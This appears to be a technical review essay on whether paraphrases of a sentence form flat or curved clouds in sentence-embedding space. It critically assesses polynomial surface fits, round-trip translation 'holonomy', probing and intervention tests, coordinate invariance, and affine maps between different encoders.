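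## Whether the paraphrases of one sentence form a flat or a curved cloud

Claim (c) is that the paraphrases of one sentence form a flat cloud. Testing this takes many versions of the same sentence, and ordinary corpora have too few. PIT-2015, for example, has about three training paraphrases per original.

### A hundred thousand versions of one sentence

Bedratyuk, who also co-wrote *LAG-XAI*, generated the versions from templates instead. The resulting dataset, CoPaGE-300K, uses three templates with four slots each:

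- The minister … that the … would bring … for …
- The teacher designed a … lesson with … exercises for … students in a … course
- The doctor recommended a … treatment with … monitoring for … patients during … recovery

Each slot has 18 possible fillers, so each template produces 18⁴ = 104,976 sentences. Smaller clouds vary one, two or three slots and keep a standard filler in the others, as in "The minister said that the policy would bring benefits for citizens".

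These sentences are close in meaning, but most are not paraphrases of one another. The same cloud contains "The minister claimed that the regulation would bring relief for farmers", and the doctor's patients can be frail, postoperative or of working age. Bedratyuk acknowledges this and considers the first template the closest to swapping synonyms. The word order never changes, so the clouds can only show how an encoder arranges sentences that fill the same template with different words.

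Bedratyuk embedded the sentences with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder used in *LAG-XAI*. For each cloud, Bedratyuk used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and kept the fewest that covered 90% of the variance. Out of 768 directions, this left 10–12 for one slot, 16–22 for two, 25–31 for three and 36–37 for four. This already gives claim (c) some support, since thousands of sentences stay fairly close to a flat surface of a few dozen dimensions.

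### Flat, quadratic and cubic surfaces

Within the reduced space, Bedratyuk looked for a polynomial equation f(z) = 0 that a cloud's embeddings nearly satisfy. The equation defines a surface, which is flat if f has degree one. Degree two allows curved surfaces such as spheres and saddles, and degree three allows more complicated ones. The fit minimises the sum of f(z)² over all sentences, with the squares of f's coefficients adding up to 1. The error for a sentence is |f(z)| divided by the length of f's gradient, which approximates the distance from the sentence's embedding to the surface.

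The table gives Bedratyuk's root-mean-square errors, along with the number of coefficients in each curved equation.

| Template and slots varied | Sentences | Coefficients (quadratic / cubic) | Flat | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, 1 | 18 | 66 / 286 | 0.077 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Minister, 2 | 324 | 153 / 969 | 0.187 | 0.0056 | 0.0000 |
| Minister, 3 | 5,832 | 351 / 3,276 | 0.284 | 0.0119 | 0.0048 |
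| Minister, 4 | 104,976 | 741 / 9,880 | 0.230 | 0.0165 | 0.0082 |
| Teacher, 1 | 18 | 91 / 455 | 0.202 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Teacher, 2 | 324 | 276 / 2,300 | 0.184 | 0.0024 | 0.0000 |
| Teacher, 4 | 104,976 | 741 / 9,880 | 0.158 | 0.0142 | 0.0078 |
| Doctor, 1 | 18 | 91 / 455 | 0.190 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Doctor, 2 | 324 | 231 / 1,771 | 0.145 | 0.0035 | 0.0000 |
| Doctor, 4 | 104,976 | 703 / 9,139 | 0.117 | 0.0161 | 0.0098 |

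The curved surfaces fit every cloud better than the flat ones, and Bedratyuk concludes that the clouds are curved. With four slots, the quadratic error is 7 to 14 times smaller than the flat error. In a check with a smaller encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in 20 dimensions, it was 6 to 7 times smaller.

The flat model is a poor test of claim (c), however. One linear equation in 37 dimensions describes a 36-dimensional surface, so the model asks whether the cloud could do without one more dimension. But the analysis had already dropped the directions with the least variance. In centred coordinates, the best flat surface is perpendicular to the last direction kept, and its error is the spread in that direction. A perfectly flat cloud that filled all 37 dimensions would therefore also get a large error. (Bedratyuk must have rescaled the coordinates or the errors. A spread of at least 0.23 in each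 of 37 directions adds up to a variance of about 2, and embeddings of length one can't have a variance above 1.)

A quadratic equation can also lower the error without any curvature. For example, z₁z₂ = 0 describes two flat surfaces that cross at a right angle. Its error on a round Gaussian cloud is half that of a single flat surface. The reductions in the table are much larger, so they need another explanation.

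### More coefficients than sentences

The number of coefficients partly explains this. In 10 dimensions, an equation of degree one has 11 coefficients, one of degree two has 66, and one of degree three has 286. Each sentence places one condition on the coefficients, so with 18 sentences and 66 coefficients, some quadratic surface passes exactly through every embedding, whatever the sentences are. All nine zeros in the table come from equations with more coefficients than there are sentences.

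The quadratic fits to the two-slot clouds show the same pattern. The teacher cloud has the most coefficients per sentence and the lowest error, and the minister cloud has the fewest coefficients and the highest error.

Bedratyuk warns against reading the zeros as evidence of a geometric law and relies more on held-out sentences, where the flat model again did worst. But the paper shows those errors only in a chart and doesn't explain how the held-out sentences were chosen.

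This choice matters even for the largest clouds, where 741 coefficients are fitted to 104,976 sentences, because those sentences contain only 72 different fillers. Suppose each filler adds its own fixed vector to the embedding, and the vectors for different slots are perpendicular. Every combination of fillers occurs, so the slots vary independently, and each principal direction belongs to a single slot. With 36 or 37 directions and four slots, at least one slot must have nine or more. Along nine of that slot's directions, the sentences occupy only 18 positions, one per filler. A quadratic equation in nine variables has 55 coefficients, so it can pass through all 18 positions and therefore fit the whole cloud exactly.

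An encoder that only added vectors would thus produce zero quadratic error and a large flat error, which is close to the pattern in the table. Similarly, any five points in a plane lie on some conic, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, even if they are placed at random.

Holding out random sentences wouldn't reveal this problem, because their fillers also occur in the sentences used to fit the surface. A better test would hold out fillers, for instance by fitting the surface to sentences with 12 of the 18 reporting verbs and testing it on sentences with the other six.

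Bedratyuk needed 16 to 22 dimensions to cover 90% of the variance, which is at least compatible with addition. If each filler only adds a vector, two slots with 18 fillers each can span at most 34 dimensions, whereas their 324 combinations could span up to 323 if the points were unrelated.

### Unit length bends a flat cloud

Scaling the embeddings to length one introduces some curvature. Every scaled embedding satisfies the quadratic equation ‖x‖² = 1, so in the full 768 dimensions, one quadratic surface exactly fits the embeddings of all possible sentences, including unrelated ones. Dropping 10% of the variance makes the fit inexact but doesn't remove the curvature.

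We can work out the size of the bend from a right triangle. When the sentences have an average cosine of 0.9 with one another, an embedding typically lies about 0.3 to the side of the cloud's central direction. Its height along that direction is then √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.954, a drop of 0.046 towards the centre of the sphere. At a sideways distance of 0.1, the drop is only 0.005. A cloud with sentences at various distances from its middle therefore forms a shallow dome, even if the encoder produced a flat cloud before scaling.

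Bedratyuk does not report fitting the same surfaces to unrelated sentences, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the sphere and the extra coefficients. The paper also does not report applying the logarithm map at the cloud's mean before the fit, which would flatten the sphere's own curvature.

### Faithful synthetic points did not help a classifier

Bedratyuk also used the surfaces to generate new embeddings. The method takes a random weighted average of a cloud's embeddings and moves it onto the fitted surface in small steps. For comparison, Bedratyuk generated points by interpolating between pairs of embeddings and by adding small random changes to existing ones.

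Refitting the surface after adding 3,000 synthetic points changed its coefficients by 0.002 when the surface method generated the points, compared with 0.157 for random changes and 0.477 for interpolation. This advantage is largely built in, because the method places its points on the surface. But a point on the surface can still be somewhere that real sentences rarely occur, and the surface method did worst at matching the neighbours of real embeddings. Its points shared an average of 64% of their five nearest neighbours with the closest real embedding, compared with 90% for random changes and 74% for interpolation.

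The classification test asked which of the 18 recovery words ("early", "gradual", "home-based" and so on) a sentence about the doctor contained. The other three fillers formed the context, and no context occurred in both training and testing. With ten training sentences per word, accuracy was:

| Synthetic points added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Surface method | 35.3% |
| Interpolation | 35.0% |
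| Random changes | 34.1% |

The standard deviation between runs was 4–5 percentage points, so these differences mean little. Bedratyuk concludes that fidelity to the surface and usefulness to a classifier are separate properties. But the test is weak evidence about the large fitted surfaces, because the method had to fit a new surface for each word from at most ten sentences, and even a quadratic equation in four dimensions has 15 coefficients.

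### Curved clouds can share a shift

Even a clear finding of curvature would not settle claim (b), that each kind of rewrite has its own map. Suppose the polite version of any request lies at (1, 1) relative to the plain version, and the very polite version lies at (2, 4). The three versions lie on a parabola, so every request has a curved cloud. But making a plain request polite always adds (1, 1), which is a constant shift.

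A flat cloud doesn't establish a shared shift either, because each request's cloud could have its own orientation.

Whether a cloud is flat also depends on how many dimensions we allow the flat surface to have. The parabola doesn't fit on a line, but it does lie in a plane. Calling a cloud curved is therefore informative only if we also give the dimension of the flat surface it fails to fit.

One could test directly for shared shifts in CoPaGE-300K by replacing "said" with "announced" in all 5,832 combinations of the other fillers and comparing the displacements. Bedratyuk doesn't report this test, but the classification results suggest that the shifts are at least partly related. With one training sentence per recovery word, all from the same context, a linear classifier recognised the words in new contexts 44% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This would be very unlikely if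 changing the word moved the embedding in an unrelated direction in each context. Since all the sentences share a template, the result doesn't show that the shift would carry over to other sentences.

### Chains of rewrites that return to the start

If rewriting a sentence applies a map to its embedding, repeated rewriting should apply that map repeatedly. Chains of rewrites that end close to where they began are another way to test this idea.

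Corradetti and Marrani (2025), in *Linguistic Loops and Geometric Invariants as a Way to Pre-Verbal Thought?*, define a linguistic transformation as a rewrite that preserves a sentence's core meaning and that another rewrite can approximately undo. They count negation as a transformation, along with paraphrase and translation, so two sentences can share a core meaning without meaning the same thing. The semantic deficit of a chain of transformations is 1 minus the cosine between its first and last embeddings. They call the chain a loop if its deficit is below a chosen threshold.

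Corradetti (2026), in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks*, studies what the deficit leaves out. Each step is represented by the rotation that carries one embedding to the next and turns only the plane containing both. The product of these rotations carries the first embedding to the last, as does the direct rotation between them. Applying the product and then undoing the direct rotation gives the holonomy H, which keeps the first embedding in place but may turn other directions.

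Suppose, for example, you carry an arrow along a globe from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole, without ever twisting the arrow. It ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. For any triangle on a sphere of radius one, this angle in radians equals the enclosed area, here π/2.

Two chains with the same endpoints can therefore have different holonomies. In seven artificial chains that Corradetti built in 64 dimensions, the deficit was always 0.122, but the size of the holonomy ranged from 0 to 1.05 radians.

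Corradetti then translated 90 machine-written passages into other languages and back into English, and embedded every version with a multilingual encoder. These are the medians:

| Languages visited between English versions | Deficit | Size of holonomy (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| German | 0.071 | 0.092 |
| French | 0.073 | 0.094 |
| German, then German again | 0.082 | 0.101 |
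| German, then French | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| French, German, then Spanish | 0.116 | 0.129 |

Corradetti chooses each rotation to connect two observed points, and such a rotation exists for almost any two points on a sphere. Even a chain of unrelated sentences would have a holonomy, so a nonzero holonomy is not evidence that translating or paraphrasing rotates the embedding space.

In these data, the holonomy also adds little information beyond the deficit, since their correlation is 0.85 to 0.91. The encoder may be partly responsible because, as Corradetti notes, it places translations of a sentence close together, which flattens the path. For chains with more than one round trip, the median holonomy was 0.117 along the full path and 0.056 with only the English versions.

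The deficits are more useful for testing whether a single invertible map could describe the rewriting. If translating into German applied such a map and translating back applied its inverse, the passage would return exactly and the deficit would be zero. Since it is 0.071, the round trip would have to apply some map M of its own, and two round trips would apply M twice. We can compare the observed deficit after two trips with what different kinds of change predict:

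| Effect of one round trip | Expected deficit after two |
|---|---|
| Adds the same small shift each time | 0.28 |
| Rotates the embedding in one plane by the same angle | 0.27 |
| Changes the embedding randomly and independently | 0.14 |
| Reflects the embedding | 0 |
| Replaces the wording with a standard version | 0.071 |
| *Observed* | *0.082* |

The shift has such a large effect because doubling a distance quadruples the deficit. The observed value is closest to the last prediction. The first trip seems to replace the original wording with the translator's usual wording, which leaves the second trip little to change. A projection behaves this way because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It has no inverse unless it is the identity. An invertible linear map could approximate this, but it would have to shrink the affected directions to about 7% of their size on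 every trip. These are medians for one language and one encoder, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Language models that paraphrase their own output show a similar pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row and settled into short cycles of recurring texts. The effect persisted across models, prompts and text lengths.

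A single invertible map T can't enter a cycle from outside. If the embedding after n + k steps equals the embedding after n steps, then

Tⁿ⁺ᵏ(x) = Tⁿ(x)

and applying the inverse n times gives Tᵏ(x) = x. The original must then have been part of the cycle from the start. An invertible map could approach a cycle ever more closely, but it couldn't reach one exactly. So if the human original has an embedding that never recurs, while the later ones repeat exactly, no single invertible map can describe the whole sequence.

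### Cosine closeness and shared information

A low deficit means that a chain's last embedding is close to its first, but the two may not encode the same linguistic information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) examined this using three embeddings of the same sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special token at the start, and the vector of a random token. Nastase and Merlo computed these with BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra and used linear probes to test them on 216 linguistic tasks.

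Cosine similarity was a poor guide to performance. In Electra, the special token's vector was almost perpendicular to the average, while in RoBERTa the two were close. One task tested whether a pronoun such as "themselves" agrees in number with its noun:

| Network | Cosine between the two embeddings | Score, average | Score, special token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | Near zero | 0.977 | 0.937 |
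| RoBERTa | High | 0.825 | 0.345 |

Two types of embedding might perform equally well because they encode the same information in different ways. To check this, Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise a sentence's pattern of phrases from one type and tested it on the others. For BERT and Electra, the network worked about as well on a new type as on the one it was trained on, even where the two were nearly perpendicular.

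A translation, meaning a constant offset between the two types of embedding, could produce this result. Suppose one type is p + s and the other is q + s, where s depends on the sentence and p and q are fixed. If p and q have length 1, s has length 0.3, and all three are mutually perpendicular, the cosine between the two embeddings is only 0.08. But a probe that ignores p and q would read the same information from both. If s averages to zero across sentences, subtracting the mean of each type would raise the cosine to 1.

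Nastase and Merlo did not compare paraphrases, and they left out encoders trained for sentence similarity, such as Sentence-BERT. Closeness should be more informative in those encoders because their training directly adjusts the cosine. One could test this for paraphrases by running the same probes on both sentences of each pair and checking whether the results for their shared linguistic properties agree more often when the cosine is higher.

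## What a good fit would show about a model's semantics

Suppose a map from plain to polite requests beats the identity and the shrinkage baseline on new topics, no non-linear predictor does better, and the map works for ways of being polite that were absent from the training pairs. We could then predict the embedding of a polite request from its plain version, at least for this encoder and for similar requests. We would need separate evidence for each of the claims that the encoder learned a rule of language, that some model relies on this rule, and that the rule holds for other models.

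### What the training put there

An encoder may place paraphrases close together only because it was trained to. Adeola retrained an encoder to ignore style, then tested it on DiSC, a separate dataset of texts in different styles. The average similarity between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. A paraphrase map fitted after the retraining would probably be closer to the identity than one from before, and the change would reflect the training pairs more than any rule of English.

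Some training objectives act on the geometry more directly than others. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) compares two ways to train sentence encoders for ancient languages. One trains a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from its embedding, with a loss that doesn't directly constrain the cosines. The other uses a contrastive loss, which includes the cosines. A regular shift for politeness would therefore be harder to attribute to the objective in the first encoder. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) added a contrastive stage after its own training on concepts and found that this stage generally dominated the earlier one.

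To find out where a shift comes from, one can fit the same map at several stages of training:

| Stage at which the shift first appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Shared words and the way the encoder pools them |
| Training to predict words | Patterns in ordinary text |
| Contrastive training without this rewrite | The general pressure to group related sentences |
| Contrastive training with this rewrite | The training pairs themselves |

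*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) uses much of this design to study embedding quality. It compares MPNet, the network behind the encoder in *LAG-XAI*, before and after fine-tuning, and includes a randomly initialised network. It also fine-tunes on one dataset and tests on another, which separates the effect of learning to represent sentences from that of learning a subject. Repeating the paraphrase fit on a similar series of models would take little extra work. The comparison should use the share of displacement explained, because training may shorten the displacements without making them less regular.

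The network with random weights is an important control because untrained networks can do surprisingly well on some measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into many features that are rarely active. On interpretability, features from randomised networks scored closer to those from trained networks than to the study's control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different method and found a clearer gap between trained and randomised networks. None of 175 candidate features reached its threshold in randomised versions of two language models, but 11 did in a third. The random control should therefore be scored with the same measure as the paraphrase map.

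### Present or used

A model may not use a rule even if the rule emerges from ordinary text. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point about linear probes and describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that encodes a feature, removed that direction from the vectors, and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) applies a coarser version to models that answer questions about diagrams. Where a probe can read a feature accurately, the paper replaces the internal vectors with their average over the dataset and checks whether the answers get worse.

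*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that any part of a text's vector at right angles to all the differences between word vectors has no effect on a language model's next-word probabilities. An affine pattern confined to that part could therefore pass every fitting test without changing the model's predictions.

"Use" has to mean something different for a sentence encoder, because the embedding is the last thing the encoder computes, and only something outside it, such as a search engine or a decoder, can use the embedding. One test is therefore to apply the map to a sentence's embedding and decode the result into text.

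*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a way to recover text from an embedding that needs only the ability to run the encoder on new texts. A language model proposes continuations word by word, and the search keeps those whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the target. In further rounds, the language model is prompted for sentences similar to the best ones so far, and a separate model then corrects the result.

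To test a politeness map, we could embed "Close the window", apply the map and invert the result. Readers who don't know the original would judge whether the text is polite and whether it still asks somebody to close the window. This requires some controls:

- Inverting the original embedding without the map shows how many errors come from the inversion itself.
- A random shift of the same length shows whether the language model tends to write polite sentences anyway.
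- The cosine between the mapped vector and the embedding of the recovered text shows whether any sentence was found near the target. The search returns a text even if there is nothing nearby.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) runs a similar test on image generators. It adds a vector for a concept, such as a smile, to the vectors of selected words in a prompt. Scaling the vector changes the strength of the edit. Adding the smile vector to "man" can produce the intended edit, while adding it to an irrelevant word has an unwanted effect or none. A single sentence embedding has no separate word vectors to choose from, so the method's success does not guarantee that shifting a sentence embedding would work.

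The other approach is to change a language model's hidden state, the vector it computes partway through processing a text, and measure the effect on the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* discusses a well-known case, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from a difference between average hidden states. Adding this vector and removing its direction each changed whether the model refused a request.

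We can test a paraphrase map more strictly by comparing next-word probabilities. If the map takes the hidden state for "What is France's capital?" to the state for "Which city is the capital of France?", the model should continue from the altered state as it would from the second question. The unaltered state serves as the identity baseline. Questions with different answers, such as one about Spain's capital, would show whether the map also changes the content.

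*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that such interventions raise questions of effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity. Selectivity matters especially for paraphrase, because a shift that makes an answer more polite but also changes the facts has failed. Even a successful intervention does not necessarily show that one fixed map works for every text. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) edits text by adjusting hidden states so that the desired words appear and the result remains fluent, but it computes the adjustments from gradients separately for each text.

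These studies show how to test whether a model uses such a map, but none of them applies an affine map fitted to paraphrases to new sentence embeddings and decodes the result.

### Which quantities are real

Some of the numbers in a fitted matrix depend on the coordinates used for the embeddings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that any claim about a representation should state which changes of coordinates leave it true. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M turns a linear map A into MAM⁻¹. This preserves the eigenvalues, because if Av = λv, then MAM⁻¹ multiplies Mv by the same λ. It also preserves the rank and determinant, but generally not angles or stretch factors (the singular values).

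Take a rotation by 30 degrees and let M = diag(1, 3), which triples the second coordinate. The matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, are:

A = [0.87, −0.50; 0.50, 0.87]

MAM⁻¹ = [0.87, −0.17; 1.50, 0.87]

| Quantity | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 0.87 ± 0.50i | 0.87 ± 0.50i |
| Determinant | 1 | 1 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Stretch factors | 1 and 1 | 1.87 and 0.54 |
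| Turn of a vector along the first axis | 30° | 60° |
| Turn of a vector along the second axis | 30° | 11° |

The same map looks like a pure rotation in one set of coordinates and a strong deformation in the other. Its complex eigenvalues are cos 30° ± i sin 30° in both, so we can say that the map is a 30-degree rotation in some coordinates, but not that it turns every embedding by 30 degrees.

Whether the angles and stretch factors of A can be real properties depends on how the embeddings are used. If a search engine compares embeddings by cosine, the only linear changes of coordinates that preserve every comparison are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. These also preserve A's angles and stretch factors, so both can be real properties in that setting. A linear classifier allows any invertible linear change of coordinates. If we replace each embedding x by Mx, we can multiply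 the classifier's weights by the inverse transpose of M and get the same predictions, so the classifier gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

Inside a model, the architecture can determine which geometric properties are meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* gives the example of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another. Ordinary dot-product attention compares vectors called queries with others called keys. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's output unchanged. The angle between two keys therefore depends on which of these equivalent versions of the model is used. The common practice of rotating queries and keys according to their position in the text narrows the choice of matrix but doesn't eliminate it.

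The paper also considers the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so their geometry is a fact about the model we have. It accepts this, but argues that anyone who wants to generalise should first show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. For a paraphrase map, this would mean retraining the encoder several times and checking whether, for example, the stretch factors stay the same. The constant angle in *LAG-XAI* has not been tested this way.

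The choice of coordinates also affects intervention tests, because a probe's weights and a displacement transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose the displacement from plain to polite is (1, 1), and a politeness probe also has weights (1, 1). Under the change of coordinates M = diag(1, 3), the displacement becomes (1, 3), but the weights become (1, 1/3). The probe's score for the displacement is still 2, but the two vectors are now 53 degrees apart. Adding the probe's weights to an embedding to make it polite would therefore give different results in different coordinates. Adding the average displacement between paired sentences instead avoids this problem.

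### Maps between models

Researchers also fit affine maps from one model's vectors to another's. These maps are sometimes very accurate, but they answer a different question. For encoders f and g, the two claims are:

- Agreement between models: g(s) ≈ Bf(s) + c for every sentence s.
- Affine paraphrase: f(s′) ≈ Af(s) + t for every sentence s and its rewrite s′.

A linear map between two encoders' embeddings of the same sentences doesn't imply that either encoder has a map from sentences to their paraphrases. For example, if an encoder's paraphrases scatter without any pattern, multiplying all its embeddings by an invertible matrix gives a second encoder. An exact linear map relates the two encoders, but neither has a paraphrase map.

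Agreement does help to transfer a paraphrase map that already exists. If both claims hold and B is invertible, then

g(s′) ≈ BAB⁻¹(g(s) − c) + Bt + c

so the rewrite is affine in the second encoder too. This is only useful if the map between the encoders has errors smaller than the displacement between paraphrases.

*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) shows what an affine fit between two encoders implies. If their embeddings h and g satisfy h = Bg + c exactly, then a linear classifier Eh + b equals (EB)g + (Ec + b), so g supports every linear classifier that h does. The converse can fail, because B may discard information. The paper fitted maps among ELECTRA, RoBERTa and 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds. Some encoders were easier to map to, whichever encoder the map started from. This may be partly because their embeddings effectively occupy fewer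 dimensions. On three datasets, the correlation between an encoder's approximate rank and the typical error of maps into it was 0.31 to 0.61.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested whether one model's embeddings can replace another's. They trained a sentiment classifier on Google's Gemini embeddings, then gave it OpenAI embeddings converted by an affine map. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to only 93.1%. It fell much more when the maps were fitted to generic text such as Wikipedia. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in many categories, accuracy across three pairs of encoders was 54–80%, compared with about 99% for classifiers that used the target encoder's own embeddings. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the affine relationship is largely independent of the task, but these drops suggest that a map fitted to one kind of text can be quite inaccurate on another.

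Gorbett and Jana also connected language models to each other's output heads, which turn a model's final vector into word probabilities. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Alibaba's Qwen scored 70% on its own and 68% through the head of Meta's Llama. Llama's score fell from 58% to 48% when it used Qwen's head. Maps between middle layers scored 0%, which they interpret as evidence that linear agreement exists only in the last one or two layers.

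This last result is weaker than it looks because, as they describe the test, it sends a predicted middle-layer vector straight to the output head, which expects a vector from the last layer. The target model's own middle-layer vectors might fail the same test, so they should be run through it as a control. They also report that the middle-layer maps fit the training pairs to machine precision. With 1.55 million token pairs and only a few thousand free parameters per output coordinate, an exact fit would be very surprising. The tiny residual more likely shows that the software solved the regression equations accurately.

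Models trained on different languages agree too. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five independently developed models, each for one language. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was 0.61–0.84 for matched texts and averaged 0.18 for the mismatched control. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted an orthogonal map between a small French model and GPT-2, an English one, and the correct translation ranked first for 69% of held-out words. The figure was 25% for an English model that had failed to learn grammar. This agreement seems to depend on what the models learned, although the second comparison had only 48 held-out word pairs.

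Models can agree broadly on which sentences are similar but disagree about fine distinctions, and many paraphrases involve such distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured the distances between sentences in each of 16 models and correlated the rankings of these distances between models. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 among the closest neighbours. But within sets of 50 rewordings of one sentence, the correlation averaged 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. The models therefore agree to some extent on how the rewordings of a sentence differ from one another.

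This agreement may partly reflect the individual words in the sentences. When Wu and Khosla gave one of the two models paraphrases, the correlation fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order reduced it to 0.22. But reversing who did what, such as by changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", had almost no effect. When both models received lists of made-up words, the correlation was still 0.31. Maps fitted between the models on intact sentences were similarly insensitive to role swaps. Two models can thus agree well even when both are largely insensitive to an important difference in meaning.

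Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, defend the broader claim that independently trained embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity share an underlying geometry. They argue that the information in an embedding lies in its relations to other embeddings, and that a simple map between two spaces suggests the same relations exist in both. An orthogonal map supports this argument better than a general matrix, which can change angles and relative distances and can fit a small set of sentences exactly, whatever they mean.

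Ramidi and Scharp reject the idea that a shared geometry must reflect a fundamental level of reality. The geometry could instead come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth that shape all the available data. Similarly, if the same rule for politeness appeared in every encoder, the encoders may have learned it from much the same text.

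### What a simple map is good for

A map can be valuable without settling any of this, first because it makes predictions. A politeness shift learned from requests about windows predicts a specific embedding for the polite version of a request about an invoice. If that prediction is accurate, it is informative even if we don't know why the encoder behaves this way.

A simple map also compresses the data. The embeddings of 4,000 pairs in 768 dimensions contain about 6.1 million numbers, while a constant shift contains 768. If the shift predicts new pairs as well as a neural network does, it is a better summary of the rewrite, and we can compare it with the shifts for formality or sentence length. We can do much less with a matrix of 590,000 entries, although a low-rank correction to the identity would still be manageable.

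There is also reason to expect some simple maps to work. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover many features from hidden states, that directions found by probes have steered models' behaviour, and that sparse autoencoders, which are more elaborate, do not consistently beat linear baselines at probing. The paper attributes the success of linear methods to the architecture of language models. This explanation would need separate support for sentence encoders, but the results make linear maps a sensible first thing to try.

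Finally, a simple map is easy to check in use. A company whose search engine returns different help pages for blunt and polite versions of the same question could subtract the politeness shift from the embeddings of polite queries. If the shift captures only politeness, the two versions should return more similar pages that are no less relevant. If it also captures sentence length or topic, the pages will probably be less relevant for some kinds of query, and the company can identify these by comparing results with and without the subtraction.
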